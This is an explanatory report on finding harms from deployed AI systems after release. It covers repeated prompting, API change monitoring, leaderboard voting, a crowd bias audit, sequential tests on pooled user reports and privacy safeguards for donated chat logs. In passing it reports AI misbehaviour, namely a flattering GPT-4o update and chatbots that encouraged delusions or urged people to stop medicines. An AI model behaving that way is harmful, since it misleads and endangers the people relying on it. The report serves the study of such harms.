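Subtle faults are even less likely to be reported, because fewer of the people affected realise that anything is wrong. Claude Code's faults were subtle, but its users were unusually well placed to pursue them because they were programmers who used it all day, kept detailed logs and had large online audiences. People who ask a chatbot about benefits or medicines rarely have any of these advantages. Aggregated individual reporting could collect their scattered reports, and statistical methods could then test whether there are more reports than chance would produce.

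### Asking the same question many times

Researchers can also look for changes in a model without waiting for complaints, by sending it the same prompt at different times. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so researchers need several answers from each period to see whether the answers differ more between periods than within them.

In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) calculated how many answers are enough. The protocol deals with brand recommendations, for example how many brands a chatbot names when someone asks for gift ideas. It measures the difference between two sets of answers with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random answer from the first set names more brands than a random answer from the second, minus the chance that it names fewer. Zero means neither set tends to have higher counts, and 1 means every answer in the first set names more brands than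 every answer in the second.

The simulations compared two conditions using one model and one prompt.

| Size of difference (Cliff's delta) | Power with 5 answers per condition | Power with 10 | Answers per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (0.147) | 1–5% | 7–8% | More than 40 |
| Medium (0.33) | 5–10% | 22–32% | 30 or more |
| Large (0.474) | 15–19% | 43–63% | 15–25 |
| Very large (0.60) | 28–32% | 66–86% | 10–15 |

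Several published studies of brand recommendations used five answers, and a sample that small would miss even a large difference more than 80% of the time. With three answers per condition, the test used for the middle two columns can't give a significant result, because chance alone would put all three new answers above or below all three old ones 1 time in 10.

Using more prompts greatly increases statistical power. With eight prompts, three models and five answers to each, simulated power to detect a medium difference rose to 97 per cent. This favours crowd tests, since each volunteer could send a few prompts of their own. But in the simulation, the difference was the same for every prompt, whereas a real update may improve some answers and worsen others.

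Żatuchin is affiliated with a company whose commercial product uses the protocol, and he has tested the protocol only on brand recommendations. He also withdrew several results from the paper's first version because they came from synthetic data. The figures in the table come from a new simulation. The 97 per cent figure comes from a simulation in the first version, and he got the same result when he reran it. That simulation used assumed values rather than study data, so the figure does not describe any real chatbot's answers.

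Automated monitoring can cover many more models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model endpoints, the addresses where other programs send prompts. The researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words instead of collecting whole answers. These probabilities reveal small changes cheaply. In just over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they could not share details.

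Many companies do not reveal these probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which the model's two best answers are almost tied. A slight change to the model can then noticeably shift the mix of answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) adds a statistical test that stays valid however often researchers check the results.

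These methods detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse for anyone. They would also have missed the faults in Claude Code, because those did not affect Anthropic's API. To catch the deletion bug, testers would have had to start a long task in Claude Code, leave it for over an hour and then resume it.

### Ranking models by votes

Chatbot Arena collects people's judgements on a much larger scale. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

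chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time. The site chooses the scores that make the actual votes most likely, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them.

Developers can bias the ranking by testing several versions privately and publishing only the best score. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions, and each receives 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents. Each score has a standard error of about 10 points, and the highest of the ten will on average be about 15 points too high. A company that tests only one version gets no such boost. New votes after the release would gradually remove an advantage due to luck, but not one gained by choosing a version that suits the tastes of Arena's voters. In *The Leaderboard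 Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

Even an unbiased ranking would reveal little about diffuse harm. A vote records which answer someone preferred but not what was wrong with the other one, and Dai and colleagues consider it a very limited kind of report. Voters also judge answers immediately, and may well prefer a flattering answer or confident medical advice that later turns out to be wrong.

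### A crowd audit of biased agents

In November 2026, Alexander, Li and colleagues used similar paired votes to learn which biases in AI agents people find most worrying (*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*). The researchers found the biases themselves by having OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play imaginary people who differed in race, gender identity or politics, 20 per group, and choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. They kept a situation if the groups' choices differed significantly.

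This produced 506 cases from 804 combinations of an activity and a personal characteristic. In one, all the non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. In another, only a quarter of very conservative characters completed the census online, while all characters in the other political groups did.

The 506 cases do not show how common bias is, because the researchers were searching for it. If a situation showed no significant difference, they could replace it up to three times. With four attempts at a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone could produce a "bias" in up to 19 per cent of combinations, or about 150 of the 804. But most of the cases seem to be real features of the models. When the researchers gave 306 of them to two other companies' models, the groups' choices followed a similar order more than 90 per cent of the time.

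The researchers then showed 500 US adults pairs from these 306 cases and asked which deserved review more urgently. Two people shown the same pair agreed only 52.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to 8,010 votes placed 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below. Randomly shuffled votes produced only 17 such cases on average. The size of the gap between groups had little effect on people's votes, except for political differences. People gave more weight to high stakes and to cases in which every member of a group made the same choice.

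Some participants did not object to a bias because they shared the stereotype. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they saw a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it realistic. Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall, and the name-tag case ranked 276th out of 306. A harm to a small group can rank low because most voters find it normal, so Alexander and colleagues recommend recording disagreements alongside the ranking and deliberately recruiting people from the groups the cases portray.

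## Turning volunteered reports into a statistical warning

When people vote on which harms matter most, a harm to a small group can rank near the bottom. Volunteered reports can reveal that harm even if other users rank it low. If a group makes up 10 per cent of a chatbot's users but sends 30 per cent of the reports of bad medical advice, something may be going wrong for that group. But it is hard to tell a real pattern from chance when reports arrive one at a time, most people who are harmed don't report it and some reports are mistaken.

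### How few people report

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied feedback from doctors at a large US hospital system who used AI scribes, programs that listen to appointments and draft the notes. Doctors using one of these products could comment on each note in the app, and did so for 467 of 50,123 appointments, or 0.93 per cent. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, and one wrote 151 comments, almost a third of the total.

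Doctors can correct a mistake without reporting it, so the low rate of comments does not show that the notes were accurate. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of 565 notes written by three commercial scribes, found verified failures in 28 to 97 per cent of sampled notes, depending on the standard applied. The audit's setting differed from the hospital's, so we can't infer the hospital's error rate from these figures, but even the lowest is 30 times the rate of comments.

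Reports can also be wrong. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes 107 comments from users of another scribe. The project team that investigated them needed a category for cases where the software had worked as designed but the doctor had expected something else.

### From a share of reports to a relative risk

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of reports with its share of users. The system raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that a group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users. Whoever runs the system chooses β.

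Suppose a service has 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 belong to one group, and receives 1,000 reports, 175 of them from that group. The group makes up 10 per cent of users but sends 17.5 per cent of reports, so its members report 1.75 times as often as the average user. They may suffer more harm, or they may just be readier to report. Multiplying the two possible causes gives the ratio:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × over-reporting

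Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate among all users. The over-reporting factor is the number of reports per harmed person in the group, divided by the same figure for all users. The number of reports includes mistaken ones, so a group that sends many of them has a higher factor.

Nobody can work out the over-reporting factor from the reports alone. But if it is at most b, and the ratio of shares is at least β, then

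relative risk ≥ β / b

If the group sends at most 25 per cent more reports per harmed person than average, its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so harm is at least 40 per cent more common in that group than among all users.

The comparison can only find harm that affects some groups more than others. If a fault doubles the rate of harm for everyone, each group's share of reports stays the same. A comparison by age or sex would probably have missed the flattering GPT-4o update, which affected nearly every user. However, Dai, Gradu and colleagues point out that groups can be based on traits other than demographics. A drug regulator could group patients by the batch of medicine they received, and a chatbot company could group users by model version while two versions were in use.

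### Why constant checking causes false alarms

Researchers could wait for 1,000 reports and test once, but people might be harmed in the meantime. Testing after every report could detect harm sooner, but repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. A standard two-sided test that has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when run once has about a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm when run after each of ten equal batches of reports. With 100 batches the chance is about 37 per cent, and if researchers never stop testing, a false alarm is certain eventually.

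Testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. With 29 independent groups, each tested once at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 77 per cent.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which stay valid however often researchers look at the results. They choose a false-alarm rate α for the whole system, covering every group and every check, and divide it equally among the groups (the Bonferroni correction). With α at 10 per cent and 29 groups, each group's test has at most a 1 in 290 chance of giving a false alarm.

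#### The sequential Z-test

The sequential Z-test counts the reports from each group and compares the count with a limit that changes as reports come in. After t reports, the limit for a group is

t × β × (share of users) + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(number of groups × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))

The first term is the number of reports the group would send if its share of reports were exactly at the threshold. The second is an allowance for chance, repeated checking and the number of groups. In the strict version of the test, C is 1/2, and the false-alarm rate is guaranteed however few reports there are. In the approximate version, C is √(p(1 − p)), where p is β times the group's share of users. This version raises alarms sooner, but its false-alarm rate is guaranteed only for large numbers of reports, so researchers using it have to set a minimum number to avoid alarms based on a handful of early reports.

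For a group that makes up 10 per cent of users, with β at 2, α at 10 per cent and 29 groups in all, the strict test needs 43 of 100 reports to come from that group before it raises an alarm, and the approximate test needs 39. An ordinary test with the same false-alarm rate, run once for a single group, would need only 26. The allowance for repeated testing and multiple groups matters less as reports build up. After 1,000 reports, the strict test needs 275, or 27.5 per cent.

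#### The betting-style test

The betting-style test treats the absence of a problem as a claim to bet against. The test starts with an imaginary $1 for each group and bets that the next report will come from that group. After each report, it multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (1 − p) if the report came from the group

1 − λ × p if it did not

Here p is again β times the group's share of users, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. An algorithm adjusts λ using earlier reports, raising it when the group has been sending more than its share of them.

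With p at 20 per cent and λ at 1, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends 20 per cent of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. Statisticians call such a multiplier an e-value. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains that an e-value must average no more than 1 when there is nothing to find.

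The alarm goes off when the money reaches the number of groups divided by α, or $290 in this example. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching $290. If the chance were higher, they could stop at $290 and make a profit on average, which is impossible with fair bets. This limit holds no matter how many bets they make, so researchers can check after each report without raising the false-alarm rate.

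If the group actually sends 40 per cent of reports, the money grows by about 10 per cent per report at the best allowed bet and reaches $290 after about 56 reports. A system that tested only one group would need to reach only $10, which would take about 23 reports. The real test is somewhat slower because its bet starts at zero and adjusts as reports arrive. The strict Z-test would take about 130 reports.

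Harm to small groups takes much longer to detect. If a group makes up 1 per cent of users and sends 4 per cent of reports, its ratio is also 4, but the strict Z-test would need about 14,500 reports, and the betting test would need about 700 at the best allowed bet. Warnings therefore come latest for minorities, whose problems are also the least likely to attract attention on social media.

*Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (Hankin and Bartroff, 2024) offers a less demanding standard for systems with hundreds of groups. Its method limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The method works even when the groups overlap, and Hankin and Bartroff tested it on the UK's database of suspected drug side effects. It may suit an organisation that can investigate ten alarms and accept that one will be false.

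### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccines

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried their method on myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that COVID-19 vaccines can cause in young men. Their data came from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. They sorted people by age and sex into 29 groups and replayed the myocarditis reports in the order VAERS received them, with α set at 10 per cent.

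Every test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The table gives the total number of myocarditis reports before each alarm and the alarm's date in 2021.

| Test | Men 18–29, β = 2 | Men 18–29, β = 3 | Males 12–17, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Z-test | 34 (22 February) | 70 (30 March) | 256 (10 May) |
| Strict Z-test | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) | 530 (30 May) |
| Betting-style test | 61 (23 March) | 80 (5 April) | 241 (8 May) |

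In early 2021, doctors were describing individual cases without a clear idea of who was most at risk. Later studies confirmed that the problem was concentrated in young men, a group the tests could have identified from a few dozen reports.

As with rofecoxib, however, the researchers knew what to look for and searched only for myocarditis. They suggest that the doctors' case studies would have led a real system to do the same. A system that checked 1,000 possible side effects in 29 groups would have to divide α by 29,000, which would raise the betting test's target from $290 to $290,000 and roughly double the number of reports needed.

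The order of the reports also seems to have helped. When Dai, Gradu and colleagues shuffled the reports 100 times, the strict Z-test flagged a group within 100 reports in only about 20 of the shuffles, and the betting test did so in about 80. Teenagers became eligible for vaccines later than adults, so the early reports in the real sequence may have been more concentrated among men in their twenties.

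An alarm would not have shown that the vaccine caused the myocarditis. Young men are more prone to the illness than most people even without a vaccine, so they could send a disproportionate share of the reports even if the vaccine were harmless. The test compares vaccinated groups with each other. To find out how many cases would have happened anyway, investigators would still need to compare reports with the historical rate of the illness, as existing monitoring usually does.

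### Mortgage refusals

The second trial used US mortgage applications from 2019. An investigation by The Markup had found large racial disparities in loan approvals, even after controlling for applicants' finances. Dai, Gradu and colleagues took data on about 183,000 applicants from three of the largest lenders and defined 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted an applicant as harmed if the lender refused the loan even though the applicant's debts were low relative to income.

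No applicants had sent reports, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, 90 per cent of refused applicants with healthy debts reported, but only 10 per cent of those with the worst debts did. In the second, every refused applicant reported. In the third, the worst-off applicants were most likely to report, so most reports were mistaken under the researchers' definition.

The table shows the average number of reports before the first alarm when β is 1.2, with the flagged group's true relative risk in brackets.

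| Who reports | Approximate Z-test | Strict Z-test | Betting-style test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy debts | 85 (1.62) | 2,002 (1.67) | 638 (1.70) |
| Everyone refused a loan | 69 (1.59) | 1,546 (1.60) | 519 (1.65) |
| Mostly applicants with bad debts | 60 (1.50) | 1,065 (1.53) | 403 (1.65) |

The tests found groups with a raised rate of harm even when most reports were mistaken. The betting test was slower than the approximate Z-test but found groups with a higher risk, and it was much faster than the strict Z-test. (One sentence in the paper has the strict test stopping sooner than the betting test, but the paper's own figures show the opposite.)

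Raising β slowed the tests a lot. At β = 1.8, the betting test needed an average of 4,629 to 16,425 reports to raise an alarm, depending on who reported. When mostly applicants with healthy debts reported, the strict Z-test never raised an alarm within 40,000 reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which does not invalidate the tests.

These results were better than the formula guarantees. In the three simulations, the most over-represented group sent 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7 times as many reports per harmed person as the average. Dividing 1.2 by any of these gives less than 1, so the flagged group could have been harmed less than average. That did not happen here, probably because groups with many refusals overall also had many refusals of applicants with healthy debts. Another lender's data might not have this pattern. Even in this data, the approximate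 Z-test did badly once, when β was 1.6 and most reports were mistaken. The groups it flagged in that case had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

The definition of harm could also lead the researchers to miss discrimination. Suppose all the applicants in one group have healthy debts, and the lender refuses 10 per cent of them. In another group only half have healthy debts, and the lender refuses 20 per cent of that half. The rate of harm is 10 per cent of all applicants in both groups, although the lender refuses applicants with healthy debts twice as often in the second. To detect this, the researchers would have to compare each group's share of reports with its share of applicants with healthy debts. They would also have to allow for other differences, such as credit history.

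The simulated applicants were far more willing to report than real people are likely to be. The betting test needs 519 refusals if everyone who is refused a loan reports it, but about 52,000 if only 1 per cent do.

### When the assumptions fail

#### Users' shares

The method requires each group's share of users, which the company may know but outsiders often have to estimate. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of users and sends 15 per cent of reports, a ratio of 1.5. If researchers think the group makes up only 8 per cent of users, they will calculate a ratio of almost 1.9. With β set at 1.75, this error will trigger an alarm once enough reports come in.

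The vaccine study also had to estimate how many people of each age and sex were vaccinated, because official figures gave vaccination by age and by sex but not by both together. The researchers multiplied the two shares, which works only if the balance of men and women was the same at every age. VAERS reports did not record race or ethnicity, so the researchers could not test for differences by race.

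#### Differences in reporting

The limit on over-reporting, b, is an assumption, and a publicity campaign can easily make it wrong. Suppose a harm is equally common in every group and 2 per cent of harmed people report it. A charity then urges members of one group, 10 per cent of users, to come forward, and the reporting rate among its harmed members rises to 6 per cent. The group now sends 25 per cent of reports, 2.5 times its share of users. Researchers who assumed a b of 1.25 would conclude that the group's relative risk was at least 2, when it was actually 1. All these reports could be true, so checking them would not reveal the mistake.

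Reluctance to report can hide a disparity. If a group is harmed at twice the average rate but sends half the average number of reports per harmed person, its share of reports equals its share of users and no alarm goes off. People who fear losing a job or a benefit may well underreport in this way. The lack of an alarm is therefore poor evidence that a system treats everyone equally.

#### Independent reports

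The tests also assume that each report is a separate piece of evidence. In the scribe study, 390 comments remained after filtering, and a computer grouped them by topic. One group contained 67 comments about sleep medicine, which appear to have come mainly from one sleep specialist. Counting each comment separately would suggest that the scribe performs poorly in sleep medicine, but the comments show only that one doctor had problems and kept reporting them.

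Counting only one report per person would remove this error, but people would still influence each other. The betting test can handle some dependence between reports. It requires that, when there is no problem, the chance that the next report comes from a given group never rises above p, whatever reports came before. But a popular post in an online community could push that chance well above p for a week.

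### Deliberate manipulation

People can also set off a false alarm on purpose. Suppose a fair system has 1,000 reports, 100 of them from a group that makes up 10 per cent of users. With β at 2 and 29 groups, about 230 false reports in that group's name would trigger the strict Z-test. False reports can also hide a real problem. If that group had instead sent 300 of the 1,000 reports, 500 false reports in other groups' names would reduce its share from 30 to 20 per cent, which is not above the threshold.

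The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator that collects complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus, says it faces a similar problem. It received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers, according to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026). Credit reporting accounted for 88 per cent of the 2025 total, according to *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (Orrick, 2026). Anyone comparing complaints across products would have seen a large rise in that category, whether or not credit bureaus had started treating people worse.

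It is unclear how many of these complaints were false. According to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026), the CFPB called its system "overwhelmed by fictitious claims". But the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) shows that companies confirmed a commercial relationship with the person named in about 5.4 million of the 6.0 million complaints they received. Most complainants were therefore probably real customers, though real customers can still send baseless complaints. When the CFPB changed its rules for credit complaints, a consumer advocate quoted by Americans for Financial Reform called the change an apparent "effort to stifle complaints".

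Filtering out suspicious reports can also remove honest ones. Credit bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share common phrases, and Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) notes that this filtering has become harder to manage because consumers now draft complaints with ChatGPT. Two people with the same genuine problem may send almost identical text because they used the same chatbot, while a manipulator can avoid repeating phrases by asking a chatbot for 230 different versions.

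#### Checking reports and rewarding good ones

Investigating a random sample of reports helps correct for false ones. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of users and sends 250 of 1,000 reports. If the sample suggests that 30 per cent of the group's reports are genuine, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else's, the group has about 75 of 525 genuine reports. The ratio of its share of reports to its share of users then falls from 2.5 to about 1.4. But this correction can't show who didn't report, and someone has to be able to tell whether a report is genuine, which is hard when the harm shows only in pooled data.

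Another option is to reward useful reports. In a workshop abstract, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation: Mechanism Design & Modeling Considerations*, Dai and colleagues set out two connected problems: how to design rewards that bring in good reports, and how to draw conclusions from reports that are not independent. The abstract describes work in progress, with a model and research questions but no tested reward scheme. Rewards could also make the reports less useful, because people who are rewarded for confirmed reports will tend to report obvious faults and ignore ambiguous ones, which include most diffuse harms.

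Economic theory suggests treating excessive agreement with suspicion. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) models a decision-maker who consults many people who share a bias and whose information nobody can cross-check. As their number grows, the best rule approaches a simple penalty on too much agreement in the direction of the bias. For a reporting system, this might mean giving less weight to a sudden wave of identical complaints from a company's known opponents. But a fault that affects everyone also produces a wave of identical complaints. The theory also assumes that each person has independent information, which is rarely true of people who have read the same post.

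### Making reports lead to action

A test is useful only if somebody runs it and responds to the result. Aggregated individual reporting (AIR) is meant to make both happen. The position paper *Mechanisms for Aggregated Individual Reporting Should be Established for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposed it at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference.

The organisation running an AIR mechanism has to collect and analyse reports, and also know which results would lead it to act and what it would then do. A charity, for example, might use evidence of unequal loan refusals to start a discrimination case. People don't have to use a system themselves to report it. Patients could report an AI scribe that only their doctor operates, and relatives could report a chatbot's effect on someone who does not recognise it.

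Dai and colleagues also make a democratic argument for AIR. Researchers working on "democratic" AI mostly ask the public how developers should build a system. Dai and colleagues compare this to holding an election and then giving citizens no further say. They argue that a government needs consent for as long as it holds power, and that people should likewise be able to object to an AI system after its release, through a process that can change what happens next.

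#### VAERS and the complaint database

To show why analysis matters, Dai and colleagues compare VAERS with the CFPB's complaint database. The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. This may help the person who complained, but the process doesn't require anyone to check whether 5,000 similar complaints have a common cause. VAERS staff, by contrast, look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Finding one leads to further research or a public notice. Dai and colleagues credit VAERS with being the first to detect several side effects.

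Academic researchers have found worrying trends by analysing CFPB complaints together, so the difference lies in how the two agencies use reports. Dai and colleagues write that, as far as they know, findings from the complaint database have not triggered further enforcement or legislation. That may understate the database's influence. Jacobs (2026) writes in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move* that the complaints helped reveal problems and bring accountability. They also informed several investigations by the news organisation ProPublica, whose journalists pooled the complaints.

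*CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing consumers' own descriptions of what had happened, on the grounds that they were one-sided. VAERS reports are also one-sided, but they helped identify the risk to young men. Without the descriptions, outsiders can still count complaints by category, but they will struggle to spot a new problem that has no category yet.

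VAERS shows that even a system built for analysis can be slow to reveal a risk. Its reports included the age and sex of people with myocarditis from the start, but the risk to young men became clear only when researchers broke the reports down by those categories. The designers of an AI reporting system would need to collect such details from the start and decide in advance which groups to compare.

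#### Finding problems nobody has named

The sequential tests need a defined harm and a list of groups, but AIR is also meant to catch problems nobody has thought of, which requires people to describe what happened in their own words. In the scribe study, Dai, Huang and colleagues used software to group comments by topic. On its first pass, the software set aside 148 of the 467 comments as noise, even though they clearly included safety problems, so the researchers had to remove topics unrelated to safety and run it again. The largest group of safety comments, 72 of 390, concerned medication errors such as wrong doses.

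This kind of grouping has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, but it could supply the hypothesis for a formal test. A hospital that noticed the medication comments in June could define the error precisely and test only the reports that arrived from July onwards, so that the comments that suggested the problem were not also used as evidence for it.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that AIR could fail if people do not report or report in bad faith, or if the company ignores the results. Outside organisations may also run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that crowdsourced data about Uber drivers' pay, no longer exists. To the researchers' knowledge, no public AIR mechanism for an AI system is in mainstream use yet, so nobody knows how many people would report to one, or how honestly.

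## Protecting donors and the other people in their records

People who donate records of a harm may reveal their health, money troubles and family quarrels, and their records often mention others who never agreed to take part. Several safeguards reduce these risks, but most also make some harms harder to detect.

### What people disclose in chats

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had shared through public links. The researchers collected the conversations in August 2025 and used a language model to search the users' messages in 100,342 of them for private information. The model flagged 8,131 conversations, or 8.1 per cent. It rated 76 per cent of the disclosures as low risk, typically an isolated detail such as a location, and 23 per cent as high risk or critical. The critical disclosures included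 passwords and identifiable people's health records.

The 8.1 per cent figure is rough. In a check of 200 conversations, the model flagged 69 of the 100 that experts judged to contain private information and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100. At that false-positive rate, it would have flagged well over 8.1 per cent of the full collection, so the 200 must have been unlike the rest, and their error rates can't be used to correct the total. Mollaeefar and colleagues call their result a lower bound because people are less likely to publish their most private chats.

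Complete chat histories do seem to contain more personal information. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found it in 34.5 per cent of 1.24 million donated ChatGPT messages. But their definition was much broader than that of Mollaeefar and colleagues, who left out religion, political opinions and sexual orientation because these are hard to judge reliably. Zaman and Garimella included jobs and habits, and instructed their model to assume that people were asking about themselves unless they said otherwise.

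In long shared conversations that contained private information, 60 per cent of the disclosures came in the last quarter. Researchers could protect users by keeping only the start of each conversation, but would miss harms that develop late, such as the delusions that Moore and colleagues traced over thousands of messages.

### People who never agreed to take part

Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer their sister's message about her divorce may paste in the whole message. If they later donate the conversation, they can consent for themselves but not for their sister. She probably doesn't know the record exists, so she can't ask anyone to delete it. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models protect other people's information, cites a real case from the WildChat collection in which a journalist gave ChatGPT other people's WhatsApp messages to help draft an article.

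Other kinds of pooled data can also expose people who didn't donate them. A driver's trip records can show where passengers live. Many of the accounts of chatbot harm that Morrin and colleagues studied came from people close to the user. Those users may not have known that anyone had described their breakdowns to researchers.

EU law generally requires organisations that obtain a person's data from someone else to inform that person, but it makes an exception for research if this would take disproportionate effort. Contacting everyone mentioned in hundreds of chat histories would also mean identifying them first, which could be a worse intrusion.

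Researchers can instead remove details about other people. Mollaeefar and colleagues replaced items such as email addresses and phone numbers with codes before the language model read the text. The same address always got the same code, so they could still tell when it reappeared. This works well for details with a fixed format, but less well for events such as a sister's divorce, which her family can recognise without her name or phone number.

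### What a model can infer without names

Zaman and Garimella tested how much a model could infer about people from their chat histories without the obvious clues. Their 1,057 paid volunteers came from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.3 to remove messages in which people stated their own age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role. They then asked the same model to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

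They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of a group's members that the model found with the share of its guesses for that group that were right. A perfect score is 1. The table shows averages weighted by group size.

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler statistical model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
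| Age bracket (four options) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The paper's figures for each group imply that Llama guessed the country correctly for about 81 per cent of people, the gender for 76 per cent and the age bracket for 52 per cent. Always guessing the largest group would have been right for 43, 66 and 40 per cent respectively, so Llama was good at guessing countries but only modestly better than that baseline on gender and age.

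Some of the model's success at inferring countries is unsurprising, since a history in Portuguese points to Brazil. Place names may have helped too. The paper's introduction describes removing names of people and places, but its methods section suggests that the researchers used name-detection software only to measure disclosures. If the names stayed in, the result for countries overstates what a model could infer from properly cleaned text.

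The model's mistakes could also cause harm. It identified 89 per cent of the men but only half of the women, often because it took technical questions as a sign that the user was male. It put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the correct age group. Researchers who discarded donors' gender to protect them and later inferred it from their chats would count many women as men, which could hide the differences in treatment they were looking for.

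Knowing someone's country, gender and age doesn't identify them, and Zaman and Garimella did not try to name anyone. But a chat history usually contains much more. If it shows that the user is a vet with twins in a town of 5,000 people, a neighbour could probably work out who the user is. Researchers should therefore treat chat histories as personal data even after removing the names.

### Limiting what leaves the donor's device

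#### Processing on the device

Researchers can avoid collecting whole chat histories by processing them on the donor's device. The donor gets an export from the chatbot company and opens it in a program that runs in their browser. The program extracts only what the study needs, such as conversations that mention a medicine. The researchers never receive the rest, so they can't leak it or be forced to hand it over.

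But the researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. If they learn of a new problem a year later, they must ask every donor to run the program again, and many won't.

The device also limits which models researchers can use. Mollaeefar and colleagues ran a fairly small language model on a professional graphics card and processed about 310 conversations an hour. At that speed, a donor with 1,000 conversations would wait more than three hours, and an ordinary laptop would take much longer.

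#### Showing donors the file

The program can show donors what it has extracted before they upload anything. They can then remove a conversation about a friend's illness or decide not to take part. Few people will read everything, though. The 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* gave an average of 2,750 exchanges each, which would take more than seven hours to read at ten seconds per exchange. A search box would let donors look for particular names and topics.

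If donors can delete messages, researchers cannot tell whether a missing conversation was deleted or never happened. This makes it hard to measure how often a harm occurs or how it developed. The program could record how many messages each donor removed, without keeping their contents, so that researchers at least know which histories have gaps.

#### Sending only labels or counts

The program can also label the conversations itself and send only the results, for example that a chatbot encouraged someone three times to stop taking a medicine. Nobody else then reads what the donor or the donor's sister wrote.

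The drawback is that researchers can't check the labels. If Moore and colleagues had received only counts, they would not have discovered how often their model flagged messages wrongly, or found patterns the labels did not cover. One compromise is to ask a small group of donors to share their flagged passages and a random sample of unflagged ones, so researchers can estimate the error rates.

#### Secure aggregation

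Secure aggregation lets researchers learn a total without seeing anyone's individual count. Each pair of donors' devices agrees on a secret random number. One device adds it to its count and the other subtracts it from its own, so the secret numbers cancel out in the total. For example, Ana and Ben might share the number 57, Ana and Cara 23, and Ben and Cara 88.

| Donor | Harmful replies | Random numbers | What the device sends |
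|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | + 57 + 23 | 82 |
| Ben | 0 | − 57 + 88 | 31 |
| Cara | 1 | − 23 − 88 | −110 |
| Total | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the researchers learn that there were three harmful replies but not who received them. Real systems use much larger numbers, so that each device's message looks completely random. They also need a way to recover if a device drops out.

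Researchers can use this method for totals and averages they planned in advance, but can't use it to examine unusual individuals. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, a single secure total would have hidden the few people who accounted for most of the AI-assisted submissions. Secure totals also make false data harder to spot, because one person could enter a large but believable number.

### Guarding and deleting what researchers collect

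Researchers can answer some questions only by reading the full text. In a restricted research environment, approved researchers analyse the records on secure computers and can't take copies away. Staff check the researchers' tables before release, for example to remove a category that contains only one person. Zaman and Garimella recommend this kind of controlled access, along with contracts that forbid researchers from identifying or profiling donors.

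This arrangement lets researchers check labels and ask new questions, but they usually can't send the text to a commercial AI model or link it freely to other data. Journalists and workers' groups may not qualify for access at all. The organisation that runs the environment still holds the full records, so donors have to trust it and its security.

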